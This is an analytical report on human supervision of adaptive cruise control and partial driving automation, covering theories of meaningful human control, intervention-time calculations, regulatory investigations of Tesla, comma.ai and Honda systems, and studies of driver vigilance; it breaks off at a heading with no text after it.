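Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's theory covers the whole arrangement of people and machines, while Sterz and colleagues focus on one supervisor. "Meaningful human control" was already a popular demand in the debate on autonomous weapons, and Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven wanted a definition that engineers could design for. They started from the view of the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza that people are responsible for an action if the decision process behind it responds to reasons and is their own. Extending that process to include machines gave them two necessary conditions for meaningful human control, tracking and tracing.

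Tracking means that the system responds to the relevant human moral reasons and to the facts that bear on them. A good record isn't enough, because tracking also depends on what the system would do if the facts were different. For example, one image classifier reliably told wolves from huskies, but apparently did so by looking for snow in the background, so it would have called a husky in the snow a wolf.

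ACC can fail this test without anyone noticing. A driver may follow moving traffic for a year, and the car will seem to respond to a good reason for braking, which is to avoid hitting the vehicle in front. But if that vehicle had been stationary when it first came into view, the car might not have braked, even though the reason for braking would have been stronger.

The theory leaves open whose reasons count. For automated driving, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven suggest that the car should follow all the traffic rules and some unwritten conventions, but perhaps not an individual driver's peculiar interpretation of them. ACC already works a little like this. A driver in a hurry might want a time gap of half a second, but the ISO standard allows no less than 0.8 seconds, so the minimum gap reflects the standards committee's reasons rather than the driver's.

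Designers can also improve tracking by keeping a system away from situations it can't handle. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven mention separate lanes for automated vehicles that can't safely mix with cyclists. In *Automated Vehicles*, Calvert, Johnsen and George give the example of a car whose manufacturer could restrict it to daylight because its sensors work poorly in low light.

Tracing requires that at least one person who designs or uses the system understands, or is in a position to understand, both what it can do and that others may justifiably hold them to account for it. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe programmers who know a weapon's limits but think that its use is the commanders' business, and commanders who accept responsibility but overestimate the weapon. Tracing fails in this case because no one person meets both requirements.

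Calvert, Mecacci and colleagues (2020), in *Gaps in the control of automated vehicles on roads*, found much the same split between drivers and manufacturers in three crashes of partly automated cars. They thought the drivers could be expected to know they might be blamed, but doubted that the drivers properly understood what the car could do or how well they themselves could react. The manufacturers knew their cars' limits, but many companies had used disclaimers to shield themselves from responsibility. Calvert and colleagues conclude that partly automated cars generally have a gap in control. Three crashes can't establish that, because a sample of crashes leaves out every journey on which the driver stepped in successfully. Their better evidence is experimental research on how poorly people monitor automation.

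### Scoring a car on tracing

A car may satisfy tracing to a greater or lesser degree. Santoni de Sio, Mecacci and colleagues (2022), in *Realising Meaningful Human Control Over Automated Driving Systems*, describe a scoring method called the evaluation cascade. Assessors score everyone involved on four aspects, using a six-point scale on which 5 is the best. For each aspect they keep only the highest score that anyone achieves. They then work down the list, and at each step the result is the lower of the new score and the result before it:

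result = min(previous result, highest score for this aspect)

The last result is the car's score for tracing. Santoni de Sio and colleagues report these results for a dual-mode car, which either a human or the automation can drive:

| Aspect | Result out of 5 |
|---|---|
| A. Exertion of operational control | 5 |
| B. Involvement of a human | 4 |
| C. Ability to understand and use the system | 2 |
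| D. Ability to understand one's moral responsibility for it | 2 |

In row C, the previous result is 4 and the best-placed person scores 2 for understanding, so the result is min(4, 2) = 2. No score in row D can raise it. The car scores 2 out of 5 for tracing, even though it was easy to establish who or what was operating it.

The scores are subjective, as Santoni de Sio and colleagues acknowledge, but a bigger problem is that a car can score well even if no one person both understands the system and accepts responsibility for it. Suppose that A and B come out at 5 and 4 again. An engineer scores 5 for understanding the system and 1 for accepting responsibility, while a driver scores 1 and 5. The highest score in both row C and row D is 5, so the car gets 4 out of 5, even though tracing is supposed to rule out this split. A better rule would take the lower of each person's C and D scores,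 then use the highest of those. The engineer and the driver would each get 1, so the car would get 1 out of 5.

### A good car with a bad supervisor

Suppose a slower car cuts in while the driver is looking at a phone, and ACC brakes for it. The system has done what the driver, the other road users and the regulator would all want. Suppose also that an engineer at the manufacturer understands the system thoroughly and accepts responsibility for it. Tracking and tracing then both seem satisfied, and Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven state that control doesn't require anyone to be acting directly at the time. But by the standard of Sterz and colleagues, the driver fails as a supervisor because they have neither the knowledge nor the intentions that the role requires.

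The two accounts don't contradict each other here, because one judges a system and the other a person. If a car could handle anything on its route, the two judgments might always differ, and the person in the driver's seat could read a novel without any loss of meaningful human control.

A car with ACC isn't such a car. If the other vehicle had cut in closer and more slowly, the driver's car could have needed to brake harder than ACC can. The car and driver together would still respond to the reason for braking harder if the driver was attentive, but not if the driver was on the phone. Since tracking depends on what would happen if the facts were different, being on the phone weakens it even on a journey when nobody cuts in that close. So the two accounts agree more about partial automation than they first seem to, because tracking depends on a driver who meets the four conditions wherever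 a situation exceeds the system's abilities.

### Monitor, decide, intervene

The four conditions describe a supervisor at a given moment, but supervising a car goes on for hours. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) treats oversight as a loop in which the supervisor monitors the system, assesses the risk, decides whether to act and, if necessary, intervenes. The intervention changes the situation, and the supervisor goes back to monitoring. Deciding not to act also counts as oversight, so the driver who watched the cut-in and rightly left the pedals alone was supervising properly.

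For monitoring to succeed, the right information has to be available, and the supervisor has to notice it and interpret it correctly. All three can go wrong in the closer cut-in. The driver can see the gap shrinking, but the car may not show that ACC is already braking as hard as it can. A driver who is looking at the mirror may notice the gap late. A driver who feels the car brake firmly may well conclude that the system has the situation under control.

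Gaube and colleagues compare monitoring to detecting a signal, where the supervisor gathers evidence until there is enough to justify stepping in. A driver who brakes at the first doubt will often brake unnecessarily, but waiting for certainty may mean braking too late. They call the most demanding kind of effective oversight "synergy", in which the human intervenes only to correct the machine's errors and the two together do better than either would separately.

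To intervene, a supervisor must be capable of acting, which includes having the authority, skill and willingness to do so, and the action must be feasible in the circumstances. Gaube and colleagues build on Sterz and colleagues by linking monitoring to epistemic access and intervention to causal power. Their account has no separate step for self-control, although a driver needs it at every step.

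Gaube and colleagues' framework fits ACC badly in one respect. They say that oversight has to be deliberate, with someone assigning people to the role and training them for it, but ACC drivers take on the role by pressing a button, often without any training. The framework does allow for further layers of oversight, so a manufacturer could notice that a car model brakes late and change its software. But the person supervising in real time is the driver, who is probably the least prepared of anyone involved.

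They also measure effectiveness by how much oversight reduces the likelihood and severity of harm. This is a useful check on the four conditions, because a driver could meet all four and still make things worse by braking at the wrong moments. But a low crash rate isn't enough to show that drivers are supervising well, since a very reliable ACC system could have few crashes even with drivers who never look up. To find out what drivers contribute, researchers would have to estimate how many crashes there would have been without their supervision.

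### How much is enough?

Sterz and colleagues require "sufficient" causal power and knowledge, and "fitting" intentions, but don't say what counts as sufficient or fitting. A manufacturer could claim that a driver who looks up every five seconds knows enough, a regulator could insist on a look every two seconds, and both could cite the definition. At 108 km/h, a car travels 150 metres in five seconds and 60 metres in two.

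Sterz and colleagues reply that the vagueness is intentional, because different situations call for different amounts of knowledge and power. A factory robot may need a stop button, while for a tool that assesses university applicants, it may be enough that a human can disregard its output. Effectiveness also comes in degrees, so calling a supervisor effective means that they are effective enough for the context. They say that how much is enough in a given context is an important open question beyond the scope of their paper, and they recommend involving people who know the task well.

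This is a reasonable reply to the charge of vagueness. A driver who looks up every two seconds may be fine on an empty road and dangerous in heavy traffic ten minutes later, so no single figure in a general definition could be right. But the paper also says that a person knows enough if they know enough to achieve their objectives. After a crash, it is then easy to conclude that the driver knew too little, whatever the driver knew. To be useful, the threshold has to be set before the journey. A regulator could require, for example, that a typical driver be able to notice that ACC has lost the car ahead while hard braking would still prevent a collision.

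Meaningful human control also lacks a cut-off. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven refer to responding to "relevant" reasons on a "sufficient" number of occasions, and the 2022 paper leaves open, for further philosophical and social debate, how much control makes someone responsible. *Operationalising Meaningful Human Control for Reason-Responsive Decision-Making in Automated Vehicles* (Suryana, 2026) calls meaningful human control "not an end-state but a principle" to guide the design of automated vehicles. A principle may be enough for an engineer choosing between two designs, but an official who has to approve or reject a car needs a cut-off.

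Evidence about drivers would help to set a threshold for adequate supervision. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven ask for psychological data on whether it is reasonable to expect drivers to supervise assisted cruise control. *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* (2026) describes one way to collect such data. Drivers in a simulator overtake on a two-way road in a car that controls its own speed, and the researchers compare how the drivers behave with how much control they feel they have. Experiments can estimate what share of drivers would catch a failure in time. Whether 90 per cent is enough or 99 per cent is needed depends on how much risk a regulator is willing to impose on other road users.

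## How much time does a sensor error leave the driver?

After a sensor error, the driver has to notice the problem, decide to act and press a pedal in time to prevent harm. The time available for this ranges from plenty to almost none, and much depends on whether the error feels different from normal driving.

### What the driver can perceive

The easiest error to notice is braking for nothing. The driver feels the car slow down, sees an empty road ahead and can override the braking with the accelerator.

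ACC can also stop detecting a vehicle that it has been following, and accelerate towards it to return to the set speed. Suppose a driver with ACC set to 108 km/h is following a lorry at 72 km/h, 32 metres behind it. ACC stops detecting the lorry and accelerates at 1 m/s². The driver can feel the car speeding up, and has about 7.5 seconds to start braking hard, at 8 m/s², to avoid a collision. If the lorry starts braking at 3.5 m/s² just as ACC stops detecting it, the driver has only about 2.7 seconds.

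A vehicle that ACC never detected is harder to deal with, because the driver's own car does nothing unusual. The driver may see a stopped car ahead but can't tell whether ACC has detected it, because ACC behaves the same either way until the point where it would normally start braking. A dashboard symbol for detected vehicles would help, but the ISO standard only recommended one, and checking it means looking away from the road.

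Glare, fog or dust can also degrade the sensors without the car reporting it. On an empty road this may have no effect for an hour, and then cause ACC to miss the first vehicle it needs to slow down for. A driver who sees fog still can't tell how much a camera behind the windscreen can detect.

### Why a radar may discount a stopped car

Some of these misses result from a deliberate choice. A radar measures distance by timing an echo, and closing speed by the change in the echo's frequency. When a car is travelling at 108 km/h, every stationary object straight ahead has a closing speed of 108 km/h, whether it is a stopped lorry, a bridge, an overhead sign or a metal cover in the road surface.

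To tell objects in the driver's lane from those beside or above it, adaptive cruise control has to locate the source of each radar echo precisely, but simple automotive radars measure direction coarsely, especially height. At a distance of 129 metres, an error of two degrees shifts an object's apparent position by 4.5 metres. That is enough to confuse a sign above the road with a lorry on it, or to place a car parked on the hard shoulder in the driver's lane.

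If ACC braked for every such echo, it would repeatedly brake for bridges. Moving vehicles are much easier to pick out because bridges are stationary. Engineers therefore designed many systems to discount an object unless the radar had detected it moving at some point. This is also why the ISO standard doesn't require ACC to respond to stationary objects.

Finer radar resolution, or a camera to check the echoes, reduces the problem but doesn't remove the trade-off. A system that brakes more readily for uncertain detections will miss fewer vehicles but brake unnecessarily more often.

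### Waiting to see whether the car will brake

A driver on a motorway at speed *v* sees a stationary car in the lane ahead. ACC normally brakes for such a car at a steady rate *a*, and the driver can brake at a rate of at most *m*. How long can the driver wait to find out whether ACC will brake?

Stopping from speed *v* at a steady rate *a* takes a distance of *v*²/2*a*, so this is how far away the stationary car is when ACC should start braking. If nothing happens at that point, the driver has the first sign of a failure. The last chance to stop comes when the distance has shrunk to *v*²/2*m*. In between, the car is still travelling at speed *v*, so the time available is the difference between the two distances divided by *v*:

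intervention window = (*v*/2) × (1/*a* − 1/*m*)

At 30 m/s (108 km/h), with *a* at 3.5 m/s² and *m* at 8 m/s², ACC should start braking 129 metres from the stationary car, and the driver must be braking fully by 56 metres. The car covers the 72 metres between these points in about 2.4 seconds. If ACC normally brakes at 2 m/s², it has to start at 225 metres, and the driver has about 5.6 seconds.

The driver's reaction time must be subtracted from this time. Measured reaction times vary widely between drivers and situations, so the 1.5 seconds in this table is only an example. The lower braking figure for a wet road is also an example.

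| Normal braking by ACC | Hardest possible braking | Window | Left after a 1.5-second reaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 m/s² | 8 m/s² | 5.6 s | 4.1 s |
| 3.5 m/s² | 8 m/s² | 2.4 s | 0.9 s |
| 2 m/s² | 5 m/s² (wet road) | 4.5 s | 3.0 s |
| 3.5 m/s² | 5 m/s² (wet road) | 1.3 s | None |

This illustration assumes that the driver can't steer round the obstacle, that both ACC and the driver reach full braking instantly, and that the driver knows exactly where ACC would normally start to brake. The last assumption is the most generous, because few drivers could point to the spot 129 metres from a stopped car, and a driver who isn't sure where braking should begin will take longer to notice that it hasn't.

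In the 2.4-second case, a driver who starts braking only a tenth of a second too late still hits the stationary car at about 25 km/h. A driver who starts half a second too late hits it at about 56 km/h.

The formula implies that the harder ACC brakes in normal use, the later it can start, and the less time the driver has to notice that it hasn't started. After ISO raised its limit on average braking from 3.0 to 3.5 m/s², ACC could handle more situations by itself. But a manufacturer that used the extra braking to start later would have cut the driver's window at 108 km/h from 3.1 seconds to 2.4.

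For slow traffic, the same formula works with the closing speed in place of *v*. A driver doing 108 km/h behind a lorry doing 72 km/h is closing at 10 m/s. If ACC does not brake until 3.5 m/s² is necessary, the window is only 0.8 seconds. The crash would be milder than one with a stationary car, but hardly anyone could react in time to prevent it. ACC usually brakes much more gently, and if it normally slows for the lorry at 1 m/s², the window is 4.4 seconds.

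Two common situations leave the driver less time than the basic case. A car with a sensor range of only 88 metres, which the 2010 ISO standard allowed for some cars, can't start braking at 129 metres because it hasn't detected anything yet. A driver who waits until 88 metres to see what the car does has about 1.1 seconds left, including reaction time.

In the other situation, the vehicle ahead hides the obstacle. Suppose that vehicle is 47 metres in front, also doing 108 km/h, and changes lane two seconds before it would have hit a stopped car. The driver first sees the stopped car from 107 metres away. ACC couldn't stop in that distance at 3.5 m/s² even if it detected the car immediately, and with nothing to follow, it may hold its speed or accelerate. The driver has 1.7 seconds to start braking, and a normal reaction takes nearly that long.

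### When to step in

A driver who waits to see whether ACC will brake for a stopped vehicle uses up the time left to brake if it doesn't. Drivers could avoid this by braking early for every stopped vehicle, but if ACC nearly always responds correctly, nearly all of these interventions would be unnecessary, and after a few weeks drivers might reasonably see little point in having the system.

A simple rule from decision theory weighs the two possible mistakes. Let *p* be the probability that ACC will fail to brake, *C* the cost of the crash that follows if the driver doesn't step in, and *U* the cost of stepping in unnecessarily. The driver should step in if

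*p* × *C* > (1 − *p*) × *U*

Suppose a crash is 10,000 times as bad as braking needlessly, and ACC misses one stopped car in 1,000. If *U* is 1, the left side is 10 and the right side is about 1, so the driver should brake for every stopped car, even though 999 out of 1,000 of these interventions will be unnecessary. The driver should leave the braking to ACC only if it misses fewer than about one stopped car in 10,000.

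This version of the rule treats waiting as if it always ended in a crash when ACC fails. In fact an attentive driver may wait, see that the car isn't slowing and still stop in time. Let *q* be the probability that a driver who waits will brake too late. The rule for stepping in immediately then becomes

*p* × *q* × *C* > (1 − *p*) × *U*

With the same numbers, the driver should wait if *q* is below about 10 per cent and step in if it is higher. If ACC normally brakes at 2 m/s², the driver has about four seconds to spare after a 1.5-second reaction, so waiting may well be reasonable. At 3.5 m/s², the driver has less than one second to spare, so waiting is probably not reasonable.

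Waiting gives the driver information. Suppose that a working ACC system starts braking within half a second of the usual moment 90 per cent of the time, and within one second 99 per cent of the time. If half a second passes without braking, the probability of a failure rises from one in 1,000 to about one in 100. After a full second it is about one in 11, so the driver would still be right to think that ACC was probably working. But a driver who waited that second and then took 1.5 seconds to react would need 2.5 seconds, and only 2.4 are available.

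A driver who waits to overrule the system until a failure seems more likely than not will wait too long in the cases that matter most. Even a small chance of failure justifies overruling a machine that is probably right, because missing a real failure does far more harm than intervening unnecessarily.

The numbers here are invented, and drivers don't do this calculation at the wheel. They don't know *p*, and they learn little about it from following moving traffic. The rule is more useful for deciding what to tell drivers in advance. It supports an instruction like "brake for stationary vehicles yourself" over "be ready to take over if necessary".

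Drivers can also prepare to intervene by moving a foot over the brake pedal, which shortens their reaction time without overriding ACC. Braking gently from 225 metres delays them by a few seconds and requires them to reactivate ACC, whereas emergency braking at 56 metres could cause the car behind to hit theirs. Intervening early therefore does less harm if it proves unnecessary, and it is also more likely to work.

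### Alerts that came too late

An alert may be the driver's best chance of learning that the sensors have degraded. The US road safety regulator is investigating whether Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) gives one in time. Despite its name, FSD is partial automation that steers, accelerates and brakes. It relies on cameras alone, as Tesla began phasing out radar in mid-2021. Tesla also introduced software that was supposed to detect when the cameras' performance had degraded.

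NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2024) opened the inquiry after four crashes in conditions such as sun glare, fog and airborne dust. In one, a Tesla struck and killed a pedestrian. NHTSA's second document of that title (2026) upgraded the inquiry to an engineering analysis (EA26002) on 18 March 2026. The analysis covers an estimated 3.2 million vehicles and nine crashes.

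In the crashes NHTSA reviewed, the software failed to detect common conditions that impaired the cameras, or gave no alert "until immediately before the crash occurred". Tesla's replies revealed further crashes in similar conditions, and in each one FSD had also lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

Tesla began work on an update to the detection software on 28 June 2024, the day after it reported the fatal crash to the regulator. By Tesla's own analysis, the update might have made a difference in only three of the nine crashes. NHTSA thinks that limitations in Tesla's data may have led to under-reporting of crashes.

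Nine crashes among 3.2 million cars show that an alert can come too late to prevent a crash. At 108 km/h, an alert one second before impact comes 30 metres from the obstacle, and even a driver who reacted instantly would hit it at about 74 km/h. The crashes don't show how often the alerts fail, because a sample of crashes leaves out the warnings that came in time.

The drivers could see the fog or glare for themselves, but they may still have needed an alert, because a driver who can see well enough to drive has no obvious reason to suspect that the cameras can't. In poor visibility, the useful intervention is to slow down before there is anything to brake for. A driver who can see only 60 metres ahead at 108 km/h has to start braking fully within about a tenth of a second of an obstacle appearing. With a 1.5-second reaction, the driver would have to be doing about 76 km/h to stop within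 those 60 metres.

NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), a letter sent to Tesla on 2 July, takes the drivers' ignorance seriously. The circumstances of the nine crashes, it states, indicate that drivers may not have known that conditions had impaired FSD, or even that they were responsible for stepping in. The letter asks Tesla for several time intervals:

- from when an obscurity such as fog first comes into view to when the system recognises it
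- from detection of the condition to any alert
- from the alert to the system switching itself off
- in each crash, from the last alert about visibility to the impact.

With these figures, investigators could calculate how long the driver had to intervene in each crash instead of arguing about whether the driver should have paid more attention. NHTSA also asks what FSD does to control the car at or before the moment it switches off. If FSD slows the car first, a short warning is more useful.

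In its letter, NHTSA asks Tesla for everything related to an internal document called "Radar Saves Us", which the regulator connects to the limits of relying on cameras alone. 快科技's *NHTSA施压特斯拉交出"雷达拯救我们"文件* (2026) reports that the inquiry also covers Tesla's 2024 decision to change the alert for degraded sensing from red to yellow and remove its sound. A silent yellow symbol is easier to miss, and a driver who misses it doesn't really get any time to respond.

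An engineering analysis is the last stage before the regulator closes an investigation or pushes for a recall. As of late July, the regulator had done neither. According to 快科技, Tesla had until 12 August to reply or face a fine of up to $27,874 a day.

### Stopped vehicles and openpilot

A more recent investigation concerns vehicles that a system should have detected in ordinary driving. Comma.ai sells a device that owners can fit to many existing cars. Its open-source software, openpilot, controls ACC and lane centring, and a camera monitors the driver for distraction or tiredness.

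The US regulator opened investigation PE26007 into comma.ai's openpilot on 21 September 2026. *NHTSA investigates comma.ai's openpilot over 5 crashes that killed 3* (Lambert, 2026) reports that the investigation covers about 30,000 devices and five crashes in which cars ran into stopped or slow vehicles in their own lane. Two of the crashes killed three people in total, and four of the five injured 11 others. The regulator has confirmed that openpilot was on or engaged in "multiple crashes", and its early view is that openpilot may not have adequately detected or responded to the vehicles ahead.

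One of the fatal crashes appears to have happened in Louisiana in February 2026. IT之家's *第三方后装智驾闯大祸* (2026) describes a Toyota RAV4 running into an empty police car stopped in the left lane with its warning lights on while officers dealt with another accident. Two passengers in the Toyota's back seat died.

A police car with flashing lights is about as visible as a stopped vehicle can be. A driver watching the road could probably have seen it long before openpilot should have started to brake. So if the driver failed to act, they may have had enough time but been looking elsewhere or waiting for the car to slow down. The public accounts don't show which, or whether the driver braked late.

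What the driver had been told about the system also matters. According to IT之家, comma.ai's website warns that stationary vehicles in the same lane can impair openpilot's cruise control, and that openpilot deliberately limits how hard it can brake. The site tells drivers to be ready to take over at any moment with either pedal or the cancel button. A driver who has read this should put the probability of failure well above one in 10,000 and brake for stopped vehicles without waiting.

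But the regulator also quotes the company's marketing. Lambert reports that the company promises "hands free driving for the car you already have" and software that can drive "for hours without intervention". The second claim may be true of moving traffic. A driver who believed both the warning and the advertisement would struggle to decide when to step in.

The investigation is at an early stage, and blame may be hard to assign. The Toyota was running FrogPilot, a modified version of openpilot that comma.ai doesn't make, and other cars in the five crashes may also have had modified software. The warnings on comma.ai's website describe openpilot, so they are at best a rough guide to how modified versions behave.

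Other manufacturers have had the same problem. NHTSA's *Autopilot & First Responder Scenes* (2022) describes an investigation that began in 2021, after Teslas using Autopilot repeatedly struck stationary emergency vehicles. In a later analysis, NHTSA counted 211 crashes in which the front of a Tesla hit a vehicle or obstacle in its path. Fords using the hands-free system BlueCruise have also hit stopped vehicles. These crashes involved different sensors and software, so the problem probably isn't limited to one company or type of sensor.

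### Phantom braking

When a car brakes for something that isn't there, drivers call it phantom braking. The US regulator, NHTSA, investigated it in 695,000 Tesla Model 3 and Model Y cars from 2021 and 2022, and closed the case on 29 June 2026 without requiring Tesla to do anything. According to *Unexpected Brake Activation* (NHTSA, 2026), owners' complaints and Tesla's records covered 25,900 of these cars, about one in 27. None of the reports involved a crash.

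In a typical complaint, the driver was using ACC or one of Tesla's more advanced systems on a fast road when the car slowed by 16 to 32 km/h within one to three seconds. Drivers saw no vehicle in the lane ahead, and many mentioned sunshine and shadows on the road. They typically pressed the accelerator, and the car continued in its lane.

Here the power to intervene seems to have worked as intended. The driver felt the error immediately, could see that the road was clear and could correct it by pressing the accelerator. The main danger is to the car behind. If a car loses 24 km/h in two seconds and the following driver doesn't react in that time, the gap shrinks by about 7 metres. That is a small part of a 45-metre gap, but nearly half of a 15-metre one. NHTSA concluded that phantom braking hadn't shortened the gap enough to cause a collision and that the demonstrated hazard was low.

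Removing the radar may have caused part of the problem. NHTSA found that some of the behaviour in Tesla's data coincided with the move to cameras alone in 2021. Tesla released software updates to address the problem in February and March 2022, and reports fell to 45 in 2024, 19 in 2025 and three in 2026 before the case closed. News coverage had probably inflated the earlier numbers, since complaints rose around recalls and media stories. NHTSA also says that closing the case is not a finding that there was no defect.

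Overriding unwanted braking is not always safe, because if there really is an obstacle, pressing the accelerator causes the crash that ACC was meant to prevent. If a crash is 10,000 times as bad as a few seconds of needless braking, the driver should override only when the chance of a real obstacle is below about one in 10,000. A driver who has been watching an empty motorway in sunshine can be that sure, but not one who has just looked up from a phone or is driving in fog.

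Automatic emergency braking can also activate for no reason, and this has been more dangerous because it can brake much harder than ACC, leaving the driver behind less time to react. In April 2024 NHTSA upgraded an investigation into Honda CR-Vs and Accords to an engineering analysis. It had received 1,294 complaints directly from owners, 31 of them alleging a crash and 50 an injury. Carrier Management (2024) gives totals of 47 crashes and 93 injury incidents among about 3 million vehicles when reports from other sources are included.

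NHTSA upgraded a second Honda investigation in January 2025 (*Inadvertent Automatic Emergency Braking*, 2025). It covers about 295,000 Insights and Passports and was still pending that December. Honda has suggested that some customers didn't understand the system or its limits. But many CR-V and Accord owners complained that dealers couldn't reproduce the braking or told them it was normal. A driver who gets either response has little idea whether the car will brake unexpectedly again.

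## Do drivers notice failures and step in?

Drivers catch many of the mistakes that partly automated cars make, sometimes several an hour. They seem to be much worse at catching a mistake after a long spell without any. Bainbridge gave the classic explanation in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), which is about industrial plants and aircraft cockpits. She argued that designers automate whatever they can and leave people the rest, which is usually watching the machine and taking over when it fails.

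People are bad at monitoring automation. Bainbridge concluded from vigilance experiments that even a highly motivated person can't keep effective visual attention on something "on which very little happens, for more than about half an hour". The supervisor of a more reliable machine has less to see, and Bainbridge thought operators would stop monitoring it properly once it had worked acceptably for a long time.

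Taking over is also hard because the driver must quickly work out what is happening on the road. Bainbridge describes plant operators who came in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. Someone who has to act at once, without that preparation, has very little information to go on. A driver who looks up from a phone may reach the brake quickly and still not know whether there is a car alongside or a lorry close behind.

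Not all of Bainbridge's argument applies to cars. She called the monitor's task "impossible" partly because a computer can weigh more factors than a person, and faster, so nobody can check its decisions as it makes them. But a driver can see that a stopped lorry is getting closer without checking ACC's calculations. She also thought that failures developing within a few seconds needed a reliable automatic response, and that a plant without one shouldn't be built if the consequences of failure were unacceptable. That is probably too strict for roads, because drivers of ordinary cars often brake in time for sudden trouble, although they are usually watching the road.

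Drivers who use ACC without lane centring have a further advantage because they still have to steer. Bainbridge noted that operators notice odd behaviour in whatever they must watch to do their own part of the work. Evidence from cars that steer themselves may therefore understate how well drivers who use ACC alone notice failures.

### When the car often gets it wrong

The American motoring organisation AAA tested five new cars with ACC and lane centring in heavy traffic around Los Angeles in October 2024. Six test drivers took turns in them over five days, covering about 2,750 km in 81 hours. AAA's *ADA Traffic Jam Evaluation* (2025) counts 533 "notable events", in which the driver thought the system had behaved abnormally or unsafely. In 451 of them the driver braked, steered or accelerated.

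| What the system did | Events | Driver intervened |
|---|---|---|
| Responded poorly to a car cutting in | 199 | 179 |
| Kept poorly to its lane | 151 | 110 |
| Failed to move off after a stop | 71 | 71 |
| Switched off ACC, lane centring or both | 57 | 55 |
| Braked too little for traffic ahead | 43 | 30 |
| Other | 12 | 6 |

Drivers intervened every 10.8 minutes, rather than "roughly every 9 minutes" as stated in AAA's press release, *Active Driving Assistance* (2025). The 9-minute figure is the interval between notable events. Excluding the times when drivers only had to get a stationary car moving again, they intervened about every 12.8 minutes. About once every 27 minutes, they had to brake to avoid hitting a car that had cut in.

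Drivers often supervised the system successfully, which should count against the idea that people simply can't do the job. But the figures don't measure what share of failures drivers notice. Drivers decided what to mark as an event, so the 533 events don't include failures that nobody noticed, and the 85 per cent intervention rate covers only problems that drivers had already spotted.

The conditions also made it easier for the drivers to notice failures and step in. They had studied the cars beforehand, had instructions to stay alert, and encountered problems often. However, AAA used the shortest following distance on four of the five cars because longer settings had encouraged other drivers to cut in. The short gap may have made some interventions more urgent.

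AAA observed that drivers can miss the icons and sounds that indicate a system has switched itself off, particularly when they are looking at the road. A driver who is watching the road, as the manual asks, can therefore still believe the car is controlling its speed after it has stopped doing so.

The two cars that allowed hands-off driving had a notable event every 20 minutes, compared with every 7 minutes for the three that required hands on the wheel. If Bainbridge is right, the better systems were harder to supervise, because drivers had less to keep them alert. AAA's test can't settle this, because the drivers knew they were supposed to look for faults.

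### When the car has been right for half an hour

Researchers at Volvo Cars tested what happens when a failure follows a long period of good performance. *Automation Expectation Mismatch* (Victor, Tivesten and colleagues, 2018) describes three test-track experiments with 106 drivers. In two of them, 76 drivers supervised a car that drove itself faultlessly for 30 minutes behind another vehicle. The vehicle in front then changed lane to reveal either a stationary balloon car or a rubbish bag in the road, and the test car did not respond.

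Of the 76 drivers, 21 (28 per cent) hit the object while looking at it. With a sample this size, the true rate for similar drivers could plausibly be anywhere from about 19 to 39 per cent.

All of these drivers received information about the system's limits, most of them in a classroom. The instructions included objects in the lane as something the driver would have to deal with. During the drive, a researcher in the back seat watched their eyes and triggered a reminder when they looked away for too long or too often. The reminders mostly kept drivers' eyes on the road, but they didn't prevent the crashes.

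*Driver conflict response during supervised automation* (Pipkorn, Victor and colleagues, 2021) examines what the same 76 drivers did in the last few seconds. The car was travelling at up to 70 km/h. The object first came into view about 11 seconds ahead, disappeared behind the lead vehicle about three seconds later, and reappeared when the car was about 60 metres away. Stopping from 70 km/h takes about 24 metres with hard braking at 8 m/s², so a driver who only braked had just under two seconds after the object reappeared to start braking. Drivers could also steer round the object.

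Two seconds isn't long, and some of the drivers who crashed may just have been slow. But others never put their hands on the wheel, which looks more like waiting for the car to act. In a separate analysis that Pipkorn and colleagues summarise, 95 per cent of the drivers who crashed said afterwards that they had expected the automation to respond, and 77 per cent said they hadn't realised they needed to act or had realised it too late.

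Half an hour of watching the car drive well seems to have influenced the drivers more than their classroom training did. They had time to intervene and were watching the road, but they didn't believe it was up to them to act.

Requiring drivers to keep their hands on the wheel made no difference to how they responded. The 30 of 76 drivers who had to do so neither steered earlier nor crashed less than the others. Only drivers who reported high trust in the automation crashed, but drivers gave their ratings after the event. Someone who has just driven into a balloon car without braking may well say that they trusted the system, since that is the obvious explanation.

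It is unclear how much of this would happen on a real road, because people on a test track with two staff in the back seat may assume that nobody will let them come to harm. Crash rates were similar for the rubbish bag and the car, so drivers reasonably deciding that a bag wasn't worth swerving for can't explain much. Most of the drivers avoided the object after the same half hour of having nothing to do.

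*Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving* used a driving simulator to compare how people dealt with hazards, such as a pedestrian at the roadside, with and without automation. Most people driving manually acted ahead of the hazard. Drivers supervising the automation made their first relevant manoeuvre later and had less time left before a collision. Yet automation had no consistent effect on how soon drivers first looked at a hazard, apart from one difference that the researchers thought could be a chance result.

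Rarity can also affect whether people see a hazard at all. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates serious transport accidents in the US, describes two laboratory experiments in *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026). In one, by Wolfe and others, half of the road scenes contained a hazard, and viewers detected hazards with 80 per cent accuracy after less than half a second of footage. In the other, by Kosovicheva, Wolfe and Wolfe, only one scene in 100 contained a hazard, and participants missed sudden, obvious hazards 57 per cent of the time after brief viewing. The experiments differed in other ways, so comparing their results doesn't isolate the effect of rarity. But a driver whose ACC works well will see a failure far less often than once in 100 encounters.

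### What people do on ordinary roads

The NTSB cites several on-road studies in which drivers handled phones and in-car screens more when the car was driving than when they drove manually. Other studies found that drivers also looked away from the road for longer at a time.

*A conceptual framework for automation disengagements* quotes Tesla users, including one who sometimes forgot to nudge the steering wheel because they were "listening to music or on a phone call or something". The car beeped and then switched the automation off. In this case the car detected the driver's lapse, whereas partial automation is supposed to rely on the driver to notice when the system fails.

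Some of this extra distraction may be sensible. Drivers choose when to switch the automation on, and they may let their attention drop mainly when the road seems safe. Looking at the screen on an empty, straight motorway is less dangerous than doing so at a busy junction. If drivers always judged the risk well, more distraction would not necessarily cause more crashes.

But drivers are also less likely to expect a stopped car on a quiet road. In early 2024, two 2022 Ford Mustang Mach-Es ran into stationary vehicles at night, eight days apart. The crashes killed three people. Both cars were using BlueCruise, which combines ACC with lane centring and allows hands-free driving on some motorways. Neither the drivers nor the cars braked or steered before impact.

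### San Antonio, 24 February 2024

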